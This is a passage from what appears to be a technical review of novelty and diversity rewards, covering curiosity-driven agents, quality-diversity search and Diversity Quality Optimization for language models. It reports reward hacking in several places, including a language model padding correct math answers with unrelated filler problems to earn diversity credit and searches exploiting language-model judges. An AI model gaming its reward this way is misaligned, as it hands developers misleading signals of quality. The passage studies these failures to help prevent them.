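A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the final error. Plain prediction error is the special case in which this estimate is always zero, and one-step progress is the case in which the estimate is the error after the next update. In the toy example, a perfect critic would estimate a final error of 0 for the corridor and 0.5 for the static, so the agent would still receive rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in the corridor but none from the static.

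They tested the reward on a 30 by 30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half show a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the left half. A model that had learned nothing and guessed grey for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5 = 7.07.

| Reward | Final error on the left half | Share of late steps spent there |
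|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

Agents rewarded for prediction error spent their time watching noise, and their models learned essentially nothing about the left half. Random network distillation failed in the same way when it used pixels but worked well when it used only the agent's position, which contains no noise. As in novelty search, the results depended heavily on which features were used to measure novelty.

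The random walk beat four of the curiosity rewards, partly because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the left half. The random walk would probably do much worse in a maze. Attraction to noise explains only part of the results in the table. Agents rewarded for rarely visited cells spent more time in the left half than the random walk did, yet their models learned much less about it. These agents may have covered the left half unevenly, or training on so many random patterns may have disturbed what the network had already learned. Bhaskara and Wang have so far measured the critic's advantage only on one small grid.

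### From television screens to text

The comparison with text is closest for a language model whose only reward is embedding distance. Such a model can write random words at any time, much as the agent in the maze could change the channel. If the encoder places those words far apart, the model can keep earning reward indefinitely, and the score doesn't distinguish new ideas from random text.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A curious agent often begins with random actions and may quickly stumble on the television, whereas a language model starts out writing fluent text and would have to drift away from fluency. An encoder that maps gibberish to one small region could also keep noise from earning much reward, which can't happen when the reward is the error in predicting raw static.

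The remedies don't carry over easily either. Measuring novelty in steps works in a maze because distant rooms take many steps to reach, but a language model can write twenty random words in about as many steps as a twenty-word idea. A reward for learning progress could in principle exclude random text, since a model can't learn to predict it, but it would also reward learning patterns that aren't worth learning. The patterns in the left half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid were derived from random pixels, and they counted as learnable only because they never changed. A fixed page of random digits would likewise earn the reward until the model had memorised it.

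Agents in Burda and colleagues' maze also earned a separate reward for reaching the goal, and some eventually got past the television. A text generator trained only on novelty has no such reward to steer it away from nonsense.

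## Evolutionary search that keeps both quality and variety

Novelty search and curious agents can both produce a lot of useless variety, because neither checks whether a new candidate is any good. Quality-diversity algorithms do check, and they look for a large collection of candidates that differ from one another and each perform well for their kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) described the best-known of these algorithms, MAP-Elites.

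### One winner per cell

A user of MAP-Elites chooses a measure of performance and a few features in which candidates can differ. For robots, performance might be speed and the features might be height and weight. Dividing each feature's range into intervals produces a grid of cells. The program then works as follows:

1. Create some random candidates and keep the best one in each cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of the candidate in it.
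3. Measure the copy's performance and its features, which determine its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, or the copy outperforms the occupant, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose performance is the distance a robot covers in ten seconds, and the grid has four cells: short or tall, light or heavy.

| Candidate | Cell | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a box on wheels | short, heavy | 4 m | enters an empty cell |
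| B, a copy of A with bigger wheels | short, heavy | 6 m | replaces A |
| C, a copy of B with a lighter frame | short, light | 5 m | enters an empty cell |
| D, a copy of C with a long pole on top | tall, light | 1 m | enters an empty cell |
| E, a copy of B that hops | short, heavy | 5 m | discarded |
| F, a copy of D with its wheels further apart | tall, light | 3 m | replaces D |

Robot D covers its one metre by toppling over at once. It still holds a cell because no other robot is tall and light, and the program is as likely to copy it as to copy B. A search that kept only the fastest robots would have discarded D and so missed F. E moves in a new way, but the grid has no axis for hopping, and E is slower than B.

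A bizarre candidate can therefore keep its cell indefinitely if nothing better ever lands there. If most cells hold such candidates, the program spends most of its time copying them. The damage is limited, though, because a useless robot can occupy only one cell and loses it to the first competitor that performs better. An agent watching static, by contrast, earns a reward for every new frame.

Researchers usually measure success by the QD score, the sum of the best performance in each cell. In the example, the score is 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. Filling the empty fourth cell with a robot that covers 2 metres would add as much as improving B from 6 metres to 8. A search can therefore raise its score by filling cells with mediocre candidates.

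Keeping separate cells can also help a search find better candidates. Mouret and Clune argue that a changed copy of a candidate from one cell may be the best yet in a distant one. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) tested the value of cells in Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. When all the programs competed for a single cell, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

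MAP-Elites works only with a small number of features, which someone has to choose. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. A text embedding with 768 coordinates would give about 10²³¹ cells even with two intervals each. Nearly every candidate would then have a cell to itself, so its quality would not affect whether it was kept.

### Features learned from the robot's own data

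The behaviour descriptor is usually a feature that people think is important, such as a robot's final position. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) tests an algorithm, AURORA, that learns the descriptor instead. AURORA uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. In one task, the input is an overhead picture of a robot in a maze, made up of 12,288 numbers. The autoencoder normally compresses the picture to ten numbers, which are used as the behaviour descriptor. It keeps training on what the search has found so far.

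AURORA has no grid. A new candidate has to be further than a minimum distance from its nearest neighbour in the collection, and performance also affects which candidates stay. Learned distances have no fixed scale, so the program adjusts the minimum as it goes:

new minimum = old minimum × (1 + K · (collection size − target size))

Here K is a small constant. If the collection grows too large, the minimum rises and fewer candidates get in.

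Grillotti and Cully tried this on the maze robot, a six-legged robot and a robot arm that pushes a puck. In all three tasks, AURORA reached nearly as many final positions as a version that used final position as its hand-designed descriptor. With more than two learned features, the six-legged robot also ended up in a wider range of orientations, and some runs found a way to roll it onto its back. In the puck task, the learned features described the whole path, so the search found more varied routes to the same place. But its solutions used more energy than those of the hand-designed version, so they were somewhat lower in quality.

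Other studies also found that learned features can work well. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that AURORA performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites with chosen features on a simulated walking robot. The method in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) learned its features from people's judgements and did better than methods that learned features without those judgements.

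The conditions favoured AURORA because an overhead picture of a fixed maze changes only when the robot moves, so the autoencoder had little to learn except position. Training the autoencoder on data from the search itself can also cause problems. One version of AURORA more often copied candidates whose pictures the autoencoder rebuilt badly, which is similar to curiosity-driven exploration. With the six-legged robot, this version's coverage of final positions dropped after 5,000 rounds. Grillotti and Cully suspect that the collection had filled with outliers, which then made the autoencoder worse.

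### Asking a language model what kind of story it is

Stories can't be sorted by physical measurements such as height or final position, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to sort texts into cells. One model wrote new texts after seeing a few from the archive. A second model answered two questions about each text, for example whether it was a high-quality story about a spy and a politician, and whether it was a romance or a horror story. The probability of "yes" on the first question was the quality score, and the relative probabilities of "romance" and "horror" on the second determined which of 20 cells the text belonged in.

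The team ran this search on opinions about eating vegetables, sorted from negative to positive, and on stories sorted by genre, by ending or by both. When the second model scored the texts, the search clearly beat four simpler methods. Its advantage was much smaller when people rated them. Six annotators, drawn from the co-authors and their colleagues, judged five texts per run without knowing which method had produced them. The human version of the QD score averaged 0.772 for the search and 0.767 for a method that reused one prompt with three hand-written examples and did no searching. That simpler method's texts also had a higher average quality rating, 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9. A search for quality alone did worse on both measures, with 0.650 and 3.5.

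The model was better at sorting texts into categories than at recognising the best ones. Its category labels matched an individual annotator's 73% of the time, as often as two annotators' labels matched each other. Its quality scores mostly rose with human ratings, but the two were unrelated among texts it scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, meaning the search may have found phrasings that the model scored highly but people didn't like.

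Variety along one axis can also make stories worse on another. When the axis ran from "hero spy" to "hero politician", many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other. The model had answered the question correctly, but the question didn't cover the characters' dealings, which a reader would care about.

The team also tried to fill a grid of five poetic forms and five tones, using GPT-4 to both write and judge the poems. The search scored 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for poems written without such guidance. It still left some cells empty, including limericks. The team then told GPT-4 which form and tone to aim for in each rewrite. This guided search only matched a method that asked for a new poem in a random form and tone each time, so most of the gain may have come from explicitly asking for variety.

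### When an embedding does the judging

Bradley and colleagues also replaced the second model with a text embedding. To place an opinion on the scale, the program compared its distance from the sentence "This is a positive opinion" with its distance from the opposite sentence. For quality, it measured similarity to "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". They compared the two kinds of feedback in four versions of the search, which differed in how they started and how they made new texts:

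| Start and method of variation | Human quality rating, embedding | Human quality rating, language model |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, standard variation | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Written examples, standard variation | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| No examples, gradual variation | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Written examples, gradual variation | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The texts with the highest embedding scores were near-copies of the query sentence. Repeating the query is the obvious way to maximise similarity to it, just as random words are an easy way to maximise distance.

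This result is stronger evidence about embeddings as a measure of quality than as a measure of variety. The embedding agreed with the annotators on whether a text was positive or negative 50% to 80% of the time, and the language model agreed with them 60% to 100% of the time. That difference is small given that there were only five texts per version. An embedding may be adequate for sorting texts along an axis that people have chosen if something else judges quality.

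### Artificial life that keeps changing

An image embedding did better as a measure of novelty in Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. Their method, ASAL, searches through simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns. To find simulations that keep changing, it looks for a low value of

average over times T of [the highest similarity between frame T and any earlier frame].

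The similarities come from CLIP, a model trained to place images near the text that describes them. A low value means each frame is far from the most similar earlier frame, so the measure is nearest-item distance with the simulation's own past as the reference set.

The team applied the formula to grids of squares that are either alive or dead. A square's next state depends on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Two states and nine possible counts make 18 combinations, and a rule set specifies whether the square will be alive or dead after each one. There are therefore 2¹⁸, or 262,144, rule sets, few enough to test them all. The team ran each one from 256 random starting patterns, and the program compared 32 frames from each run.

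According to Kumar and colleagues, the rule sets with the best scores produced complex patterns that neither settled down nor exploded. The most famous such rule set, Conway's Game of Life, ranked in the top 5%, but this is only modest support for the score because that group contains about 13,000 rule sets. The team judged the winners by eye, and no independent raters checked whether they were interesting.

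CLIP probably keeps noise from inflating this score, because it ignores differences people can't see. Some rule sets produce frames that look like television static, and no two of these frames have the same pixels. But they look alike and would have similar captions, so CLIP probably gives them similar vectors, and new static would score as a repeat. When the team searched for novelty in raw pixels instead, the winning simulation converged in CLIP's space, while the one chosen with CLIP kept moving.

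The limited choice of rules probably helped too. Kumar and colleagues excluded neural cellular automata, whose rules are neural networks, from the search for lasting novelty because they suspected that such a flexible system might not produce meaningful structure. They also excluded Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, and Boids, which simulates flocks of birds, because early tests suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there. The evidence for novelty over time comes from one small family of simulations.

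Another search, run in Lenia and Boids, collected 8,192 simulations that differed from one another. Each round added 32 changed copies and then removed the 32 simulations closest to their neighbours, with no test of quality. Lenia produced shapes that resembled cells and bacteria, and Boids produced flocks, circles and snaking lines. The Lenia search began around a lifelike pattern a researcher had already found, which gave it some of the protection that a language model gets from writing fluent text at the start. A follow-up, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), uses a second model to propose each new target in words, so the search is guided by a described result instead of by distance alone.

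### Using distance to reject copies

Program-evolution systems use embeddings in a less risky way. A language model edits a program, the system runs and scores the result, and the better programs become the starting points for more edits. Language models often propose nearly the same edit again, and running each near-duplicate wastes time.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) added a filter for such copies. Before running a new program, the system embeds the part of the code that can change and finds the most similar program in the same group. If their cosine similarity is above 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system asks for another edit if it isn't.

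The team tested the filter on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Rejecting every program above the threshold gave much better results than accepting everything. Adding the language model as a second check helped only slightly. The full system used about 150 programs to beat a solution by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolution system. Earlier systems typically needed thousands.

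This design does not reward distance. A program at distance 0.06 from its nearest neighbour and one at distance 0.9 both pass, and after that only their scores on the task matter. Code that is strange but scores poorly wastes one run at most.

The filter can still make mistakes if code embeddings reflect wording more than content, as the text embeddings in Adeola's experiment did. It could reject a program with one improved constant and accept an old program with new variable names and comments. The language model checks only rejected programs, so it can correct only the first mistake. This second opinion added little on the circle problem, so the filter probably wasn't blocking many good programs there.

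Later work gives a mixed picture of how much the details matter:

- *CUCo* (2026) uses a similar filter to stop its search from repeatedly proposing small rewordings of the current best program.
- *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compared thresholds of 0.95 and 0.8, with and without a language-model judge, and a version that removed duplicates. The scores mostly differed by less than their margins of error.
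- *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) tested a filter based on shared fragments of code, in a system that designs neural networks and trains on its own accepted designs. Without the filter, near-copies piled up although accuracy stayed acceptable. With the filter but no minimum accuracy, weak designs entered the training data.

Rejecting copies doesn't guarantee that a search will explore widely. When Lange and colleagues started ShinkaEvolve from strong solutions to programming-contest problems, it improved them by about 2.3% on average but tended to stay close to the original algorithms. Many small edits can pass a 0.95 similarity threshold without changing the basic approach.

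Some systems give embedding distance a larger role. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system whose MAP-Elites grid has one axis for program length and another for distance between code embeddings. An odd program could therefore occupy its own cell, though it would still have to pass the system's tests.

A language model can also judge whether an entry is new. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a model compares each new entry with its nearest neighbours in the archive. The archive grew throughout the run, but the mean pairwise embedding distance barely changed after about 100 evaluations. The paper suggests that later entries were distinct ideas within a region the archive already covered. This is plausible, because mean pairwise distance hardly rises once a collection has several topics. But archive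 size and mean distance would have followed the same curves if the model had accepted trivial variations.

### Endless trivial tasks

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that no simple formula can separate interesting variety from trivial variety. Their example is an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Every arrangement is new, and the agent can learn to produce each one, so neither a novelty reward nor a learning-progress reward will make it stop. They expect other formulas to fail too, because of Goodhart's law.

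Zhang and colleagues instead asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting. Their program first gives each task a weight based on how fast the agent's success rate is changing. It then tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and the model labels the others interesting or boring. The program multiplies the weight of any task labeled boring by 0.001.

They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 impossible ones. If the agent were learning all the possible tasks equally fast, the boring ones would take up 90/105, or 86%, of its training. With the language model's labels, their share would fall to 0.09/15.09, or 0.6%. The team also used BabyAI, a simple grid world, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen in which GPT-4 invented new tasks. The table shows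 how many tasks the agents learned:

| Tasks | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The agent guided by the language model learned more tasks overall, even counting the boring ones. In Crafter and BabyAI, it did almost as well as an agent guided by an ideal judge the researchers had built. The kitchen result is less convincing, because the other two methods trained on randomly assembled tasks of up to ten steps, and most of those tasks were too hard.

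These experiments support only part of the argument. The boring tasks in Crafter were mostly the same task with a different number, and in further tests they were combinations or synonyms of interesting ones, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". An embedding filter might catch many of these too, but the main comparisons didn't include one. It is harder to filter out a task that differs from all earlier tasks but still isn't worth learning.

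*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) finds the archived tasks most similar to a new one, then asks a language model whether the new task is interesting compared with them. Similarity only determines which archived tasks the model sees.

The language model judge could itself be gamed. Zhang and colleagues expect that a task generator trained to score well with the judge would eventually produce tasks that the judge labels interesting and people don't, and they suggest updating the judge with new human ratings. Their own experiments did little to test this risk, because the agent learned to do tasks, not to describe them attractively, and so had no way to influence the labels.

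Judges seem to fail under stronger optimization pressure. Bradley and colleagues' search may already have exploited its judge at the top of the quality scale, even though it only selected texts and didn't train the model that wrote them. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes training that rewarded a model when a Qwen judge found its approaches to mathematics problems varied. A separate GPT judge, which the researchers had calibrated against human ratings, found less variety after this training than after training for correct answers alone.

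A language model used as a judge has biases even when nobody is trying to game it. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of mathematics problems. The models' interest ratings usually rose with their difficulty ratings, and they didn't reproduce the range of opinion among people. A search guided by such a model might therefore favour hard problems and miss others that some people would enjoy.

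## Training a language model to spread out its answers

Developers can train a model to answer the same question in different ways, instead of keeping a varied archive of its outputs. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, usually makes a model's answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed several versions of a model through this process and found that their answers converged more in meaning than in wording. One version lost 78% of its diversity on one test that calls for a range of viewpoints and 79% on another.

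*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), a method that directly rewards a model for giving answers whose embeddings differ. DQO made answers more varied, but in one experiment the model also learned to game it.

### Learning from groups of answers

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model answers one prompt several times and a program scores each answer. For open-ended tasks, the scorer is usually a reward model, a second language model trained to predict which answers people prefer. GRPO, a common method, then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If four answers score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the average is 6, so the first gets +2, the second 0 and the other two −1. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last two less probable. PPO,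 an older method, uses an estimate from another network instead of the group average.

Nothing here rewards variety. If Tokyo scores slightly better than other cities as a travel recommendation, each round of training makes it a little more probable, until the model rarely recommends anywhere else. DQO therefore adds a bonus for the group as a whole. For k answers y₁ to y_k to a prompt x, it maximises the average of

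Σ r(x, yᵢ) + α · log det(L) − β · KL

r is the quality reward and α is the weight on diversity. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the penalty for moving. L is a k-by-k matrix of the cosine similarities between the answers' embeddings, and det(L) is its determinant.

### Why the determinant is a volume

For two answers with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². If the embeddings are arrows of length 1, this is the squared area of the parallelogram they span. The area shrinks from 1 to 0 as the arrows turn from a right angle to the same direction. For three answers, the determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box their arrows span, and the same holds for more answers in higher dimensions. If two answers are identical, the box is flat and the determinant is zero, however far away the other answers are.

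An arrow's length can represent the quality of its answer. Doubling one arrow's length quadruples the squared volume. Chen and colleagues prove that, when α = β, the ideal model would choose each group of answers with probability proportional to its squared volume. Each arrow's length would depend on the answer's quality reward and its probability under the original model. Gibberish should have a very short arrow, because the original model rarely writes it and a good reward model gives it a low score.

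A single duplicate makes the determinant zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which would overwhelm every other part of the reward. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to each number on the table's diagonal, which changes the determinant to det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose a model gives four answers that form two pairs of duplicates, and the embeddings of one pair are at right angles to those of the other. Two of the six cosine distances between answers are 0 and four are 1, so the mean is 0.67. Another model gives four different answers, and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.4. Their mean distance is 0.60, so the repetitive answers score higher.

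The determinant is the product of the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much the group extends along each of four perpendicular directions. They are 2, 2, 0 and 0 for the duplicates, and 2.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 for the distinct answers. Adding the identity matrix adds 1 to each:

duplicates: 3 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 9

distinct answers: 3.2 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 13.1

The determinant therefore ranks the distinct answers first. Four copies of one answer would score 5, and four answers whose embeddings are at right angles would score 16, the maximum. But like mean distance, the determinant doesn't measure whether answers make sense, so four strings of random words could also score close to 16.

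### Two favourite cities

Chen and colleagues compared the two diversity scores on a simple task. They asked a model to recommend a city and give a reason, trained it in three ways, and sampled 100 answers from each version:

| Training reward | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
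| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

Training with mean pairwise distance as the reward led the model to concentrate on two cities. For a given number of answers, this measure depends only on the length of their mean vector. To see how it can favor repetition, suppose answers A and B are at distance 1, and C is at distance 0.4 from both. The mean distance is 0.67 for A, B, A and 0.60 for A, B, C, so repeating A scores higher than including C. With the determinant, the scores are 6 for A, B, A and 6.56 for A, B, C, so including C scores higher.

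In the city experiment, the increase from four cities to eleven exaggerates the improvement, because seven of the eleven appeared only once. Two randomly chosen recommendations would name the same city 94% of the time after training on quality alone, 38% with the pairwise-distance reward and 29% with the determinant reward. Most of the gain therefore came from adding either diversity reward. The task is also a weak test of quality, since almost any well-known city is an acceptable answer.

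### Giving credit to the right answer

A group score doesn't show which answers made the group diverse. DQO credits each answer with what it adds:

credit for yᵢ = α · log [det(L + I) with all k answers / det(L + I) without yᵢ]

With α = 1, each duplicate in the earlier example gets a credit of log(9/6) = 0.41, and each distinct answer gets log(13.1/7.2) = 0.60. Chen and colleagues use this formula because it makes training less noisy.

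How credit for diversity is assigned matters especially with GRPO, because subtracting the group average can cancel a diversity bonus. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem. An unusual answer increases the other answers' distance bonuses as well as its own, which raises the average subtracted from its reward. In a group of two, both answers get the same distance bonus, so subtracting the average removes it entirely. A third of the bonus's proper weight survives in a group of four and three-sevenths in a group of eight, but the fraction stays below half at any group size. If every answer gets the same bonus for the group's diversity, all of it is lost.

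One experiment used survey questions and a reward meant to make a model's answers match the spread of human opinion. The reward, which didn't use embeddings, penalised answers that agreed with others in the group. With two answers per question, GRPO pushed the model toward the majority answer and raised its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08. A model trained for diversity can therefore stay repetitive even if the diversity score is sound.

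### A correct answer followed by filler

The clearest example of gaming occurred on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Chen and colleagues first used an outcome reward, which checks only whether the final answer is correct. The model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing about something else.

In one problem, Gretchen had 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins, and the model had to find the total. It correctly answered 110, then started an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The correct answer had already secured the outcome reward, and the extra text could vary between attempts, so the embeddings moved apart without any change in how the model solved the problem.

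The team tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity bonus by the cosine similarity between the response and the prompt. The model adapted by adding filler that resembled the question. After correctly working out that Bobby's lunches and breaks added up to five hours a week, it wrote and answered a new problem about walking Bobby's dog. The shared name and style probably kept the similarity high. As with the Conditional DAT, an embedding was a poor check on relevance when the system was also rewarded for embedding distance.

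Replacing the outcome reward with a reward model stopped the exploit. The outcome reward depended on only one part of the text, while the embedding covered all of it, so the model could change the rest to increase diversity without losing the outcome reward. The reward model scores the whole response, so a correct solution followed by an irrelevant problem can lose more in quality than it gains in diversity. Giving a diversity bonus only to correct answers wouldn't have solved this, because the padded answers were correct. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also warns that a model can exploit a reward for diversity alone by giving irrelevant or wordy answers, and combines its quality gate with a length penalty.

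Developers like outcome rewards for mathematics because they are simple and hard to earn with a wrong answer. The reward model in this fix can make mistakes, which a longer or more intensive training run might exploit. Chen and colleagues didn't see this happen after the change, but they trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, for only three passes through the data.

### How much diversity to buy

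The reward model protects quality only if the diversity bonus is small enough. Chen and colleagues varied α and replaced the identity matrix I with γI, adding γ instead of 1 to the diagonal. A smaller γ penalises near-duplicates more heavily.

In a group of four, an answer gets the least credit when it is the fourth copy of the same text and the most when its embedding is at a right angle to those of the other three. With α = 1 and γ = 1, these credits are log(5/4) = 0.22 and log 2 = 0.69, a difference of 0.47. With γ = 0.1, the difference is 2.12. The team divided the quality rewards by a typical maximum, so a difference of 2.12 can outweigh almost any loss of quality.

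The table shows this calculated difference and the results on Dolly, a set of general instructions. Variety is the share of four-word sequences that are unique across ten answers, and quality is the reward model's score.

| α | γ | Largest difference in credit | Variety | Quality, one answer | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 6.47 | 8.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 6.31 | 8.72 |
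| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 6.04 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |

Reducing γ from 1 to 0.5 with α = 1 increased variety and slightly improved quality. Reducing it to 0.1 made nearly every four-word sequence unique but cut quality from 6.56 to 3.44. Even the best of ten answers at that setting was slightly worse than a single answer at the default setting. Halving α at γ = 0.1 prevented most of this loss of quality, as the calculated difference would suggest.

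On GSM8K, the model tolerated more pressure to vary its answers. With α = 2, reducing γ from 1 to 0.5 increased variety from 0.54 to 0.59 and the share of problems solved on one attempt from 76.7% to 78.0%. At γ = 0.1, variety reached 0.88 but accuracy fell to 63.5%. Raising α to 5 with γ = 1 didn't reduce accuracy, which was 77.7%, with variety at 0.62. A designer would have to find the safe range separately for each task, using a measure of quality that doesn't come from the embeddings.

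### Different words or different solutions

DQO increased variety moderately at its default setting. Compared with training on quality alone, the share of unique four-word sequences rose from 0.64 to 0.69 on Dolly and from 0.32 to 0.42 on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues also tried four other encoders, two on each of their four tasks, and got broadly similar results, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one particular embedding.

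The evidence on quality for Dolly is weaker. DQO scored 5.92, compared with 5.65 for PPO, but Chen and colleagues report 6.56 for the same setting in another comparison, a discrepancy larger than DQO's gain over PPO. The reward model that scored the answers was also used in training, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model learned to score higher without writing better answers.

GSM8K provides a better check because its problems have known answers. Accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, from 76.8% with GRPO to 76.3% with DQO. But the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, which suggests that some of the added variety was useful. Embeddings weren't necessary for this gain, since a method that encourages less predictable word choices reached 92.6%. That method did worse than DQO on Dolly's quality score, though.

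Chen and colleagues also asked people to compare the diversity of answers to 18 prompts. On a scale where 1 favoured DQO and 0.5 meant no difference, the average rating was 0.66. Chen and colleagues describe these ratings as highly correlated with those of GPT-4o-mini, their automated judge, but the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.4. Both sets of ratings favoured DQO overall, but they often differed on which prompts showed the largest difference.

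A later test on mathematics, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found little sign of new ways to solve problems. It counted the different approaches in 16 correct solutions, using a language-model judge that agreed with human labels 85% of the time. The table also shows the share of problems solved on one attempt.

| Training | Approaches, 3B model | Approaches, 7B model | Accuracy, 3B model | Accuracy, 7B model |
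|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 | 15.2% | 19.1% |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 | 27.8% | 37.1% |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 | 26.5% | 31.9% |

DQO preserved approaches slightly better than GRPO in the smaller model but clearly worse in the larger one, where it also solved fewer problems. The study offers two errors in measured similarity as an explanation. Small changes that keep the same approach, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to put two versions of one approach further apart than solutions that used different approaches. Correct solutions also share a lot of text, such as the conditions of the problem, which can hide a real difference in method. A determinant has both errors because it is computed from the same similarities.

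### Giving rare stories more weight

A less direct way to use embedding distance is to change which existing texts a model learns from most. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) did this with stories from a Reddit forum where several people may respond to the same prompt. Readers' votes showed which stories they preferred.

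Their method adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred to the other. For each pair, the adapted loss is

loss = −δ · log σ(m)

Here m measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred story relative to the other one, and σ maps m to a number between 0 and 1. Chung and colleagues add δ to ordinary DPO and set it according to the preferred story's average embedding distance from the other stories for the same prompt, so unusual stories that readers liked have more influence on training.

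The method calculates the weights by rescaling the distances so that the smallest becomes 0 and the weights add up to the number of stories. If four stories have average distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, their weights are 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29. Because the most typical story has a weight of 0, the model learns nothing from pairs in which it won. At least half the prompts in the training data had only two stories, in which case both weights are 1 and the method is the same as ordinary DPO.

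This design is much harder to game than DQO. People wrote the stories before training started, so the model can't get a larger weight by producing something strange. An off-topic story could still get a high weight, but only if readers preferred it to another story.

The best version combined distance in meaning with distance in writing style. Chung and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o and ordinary DPO on 50 prompts each, using four stories per system. Raters chose which set contained the best story and which was more diverse, or said it was hard to decide:

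| Comparison | Best story | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Weighted DPO against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in quality between the two kinds of DPO. The comparison with ordinary DPO is the better test of the weights, because GPT-4o had not had the same training on Reddit stories. But raters agreed much less about diversity in that comparison, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, than in the one with GPT-4o, where it was 0.95.

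The five raters were authors of the paper, but didn't know which system had produced which stories. They read summaries of about 100 words, which would hide clumsy prose. Asking for the best story in each set may also favour varied sets, which are more likely to contain one standout even if their average story is no better.

Some of the added diversity may have come from stories unrelated to the prompt. Given a prompt about a new king who is shaking, GPT-4o wrote four stories, all about a nervous new leader. The weighted model's stories were about a president who couldn't take a life, a young bear who became king, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child who discovered a family tradition of hunting sea spirits. The last two, at least in summary, have no obvious connection to the prompt.

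The method also needs enough stories per prompt. When Chung and colleagues used at most four, quality fell, probably because more of the preferred stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced the gain in diversity.

Embedding distance can also miss patterns that a regular reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories from models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening. Chung and colleagues' raters, who saw only plot summaries, could easily have missed such repetition.

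## Paying for difference only when the answer is good

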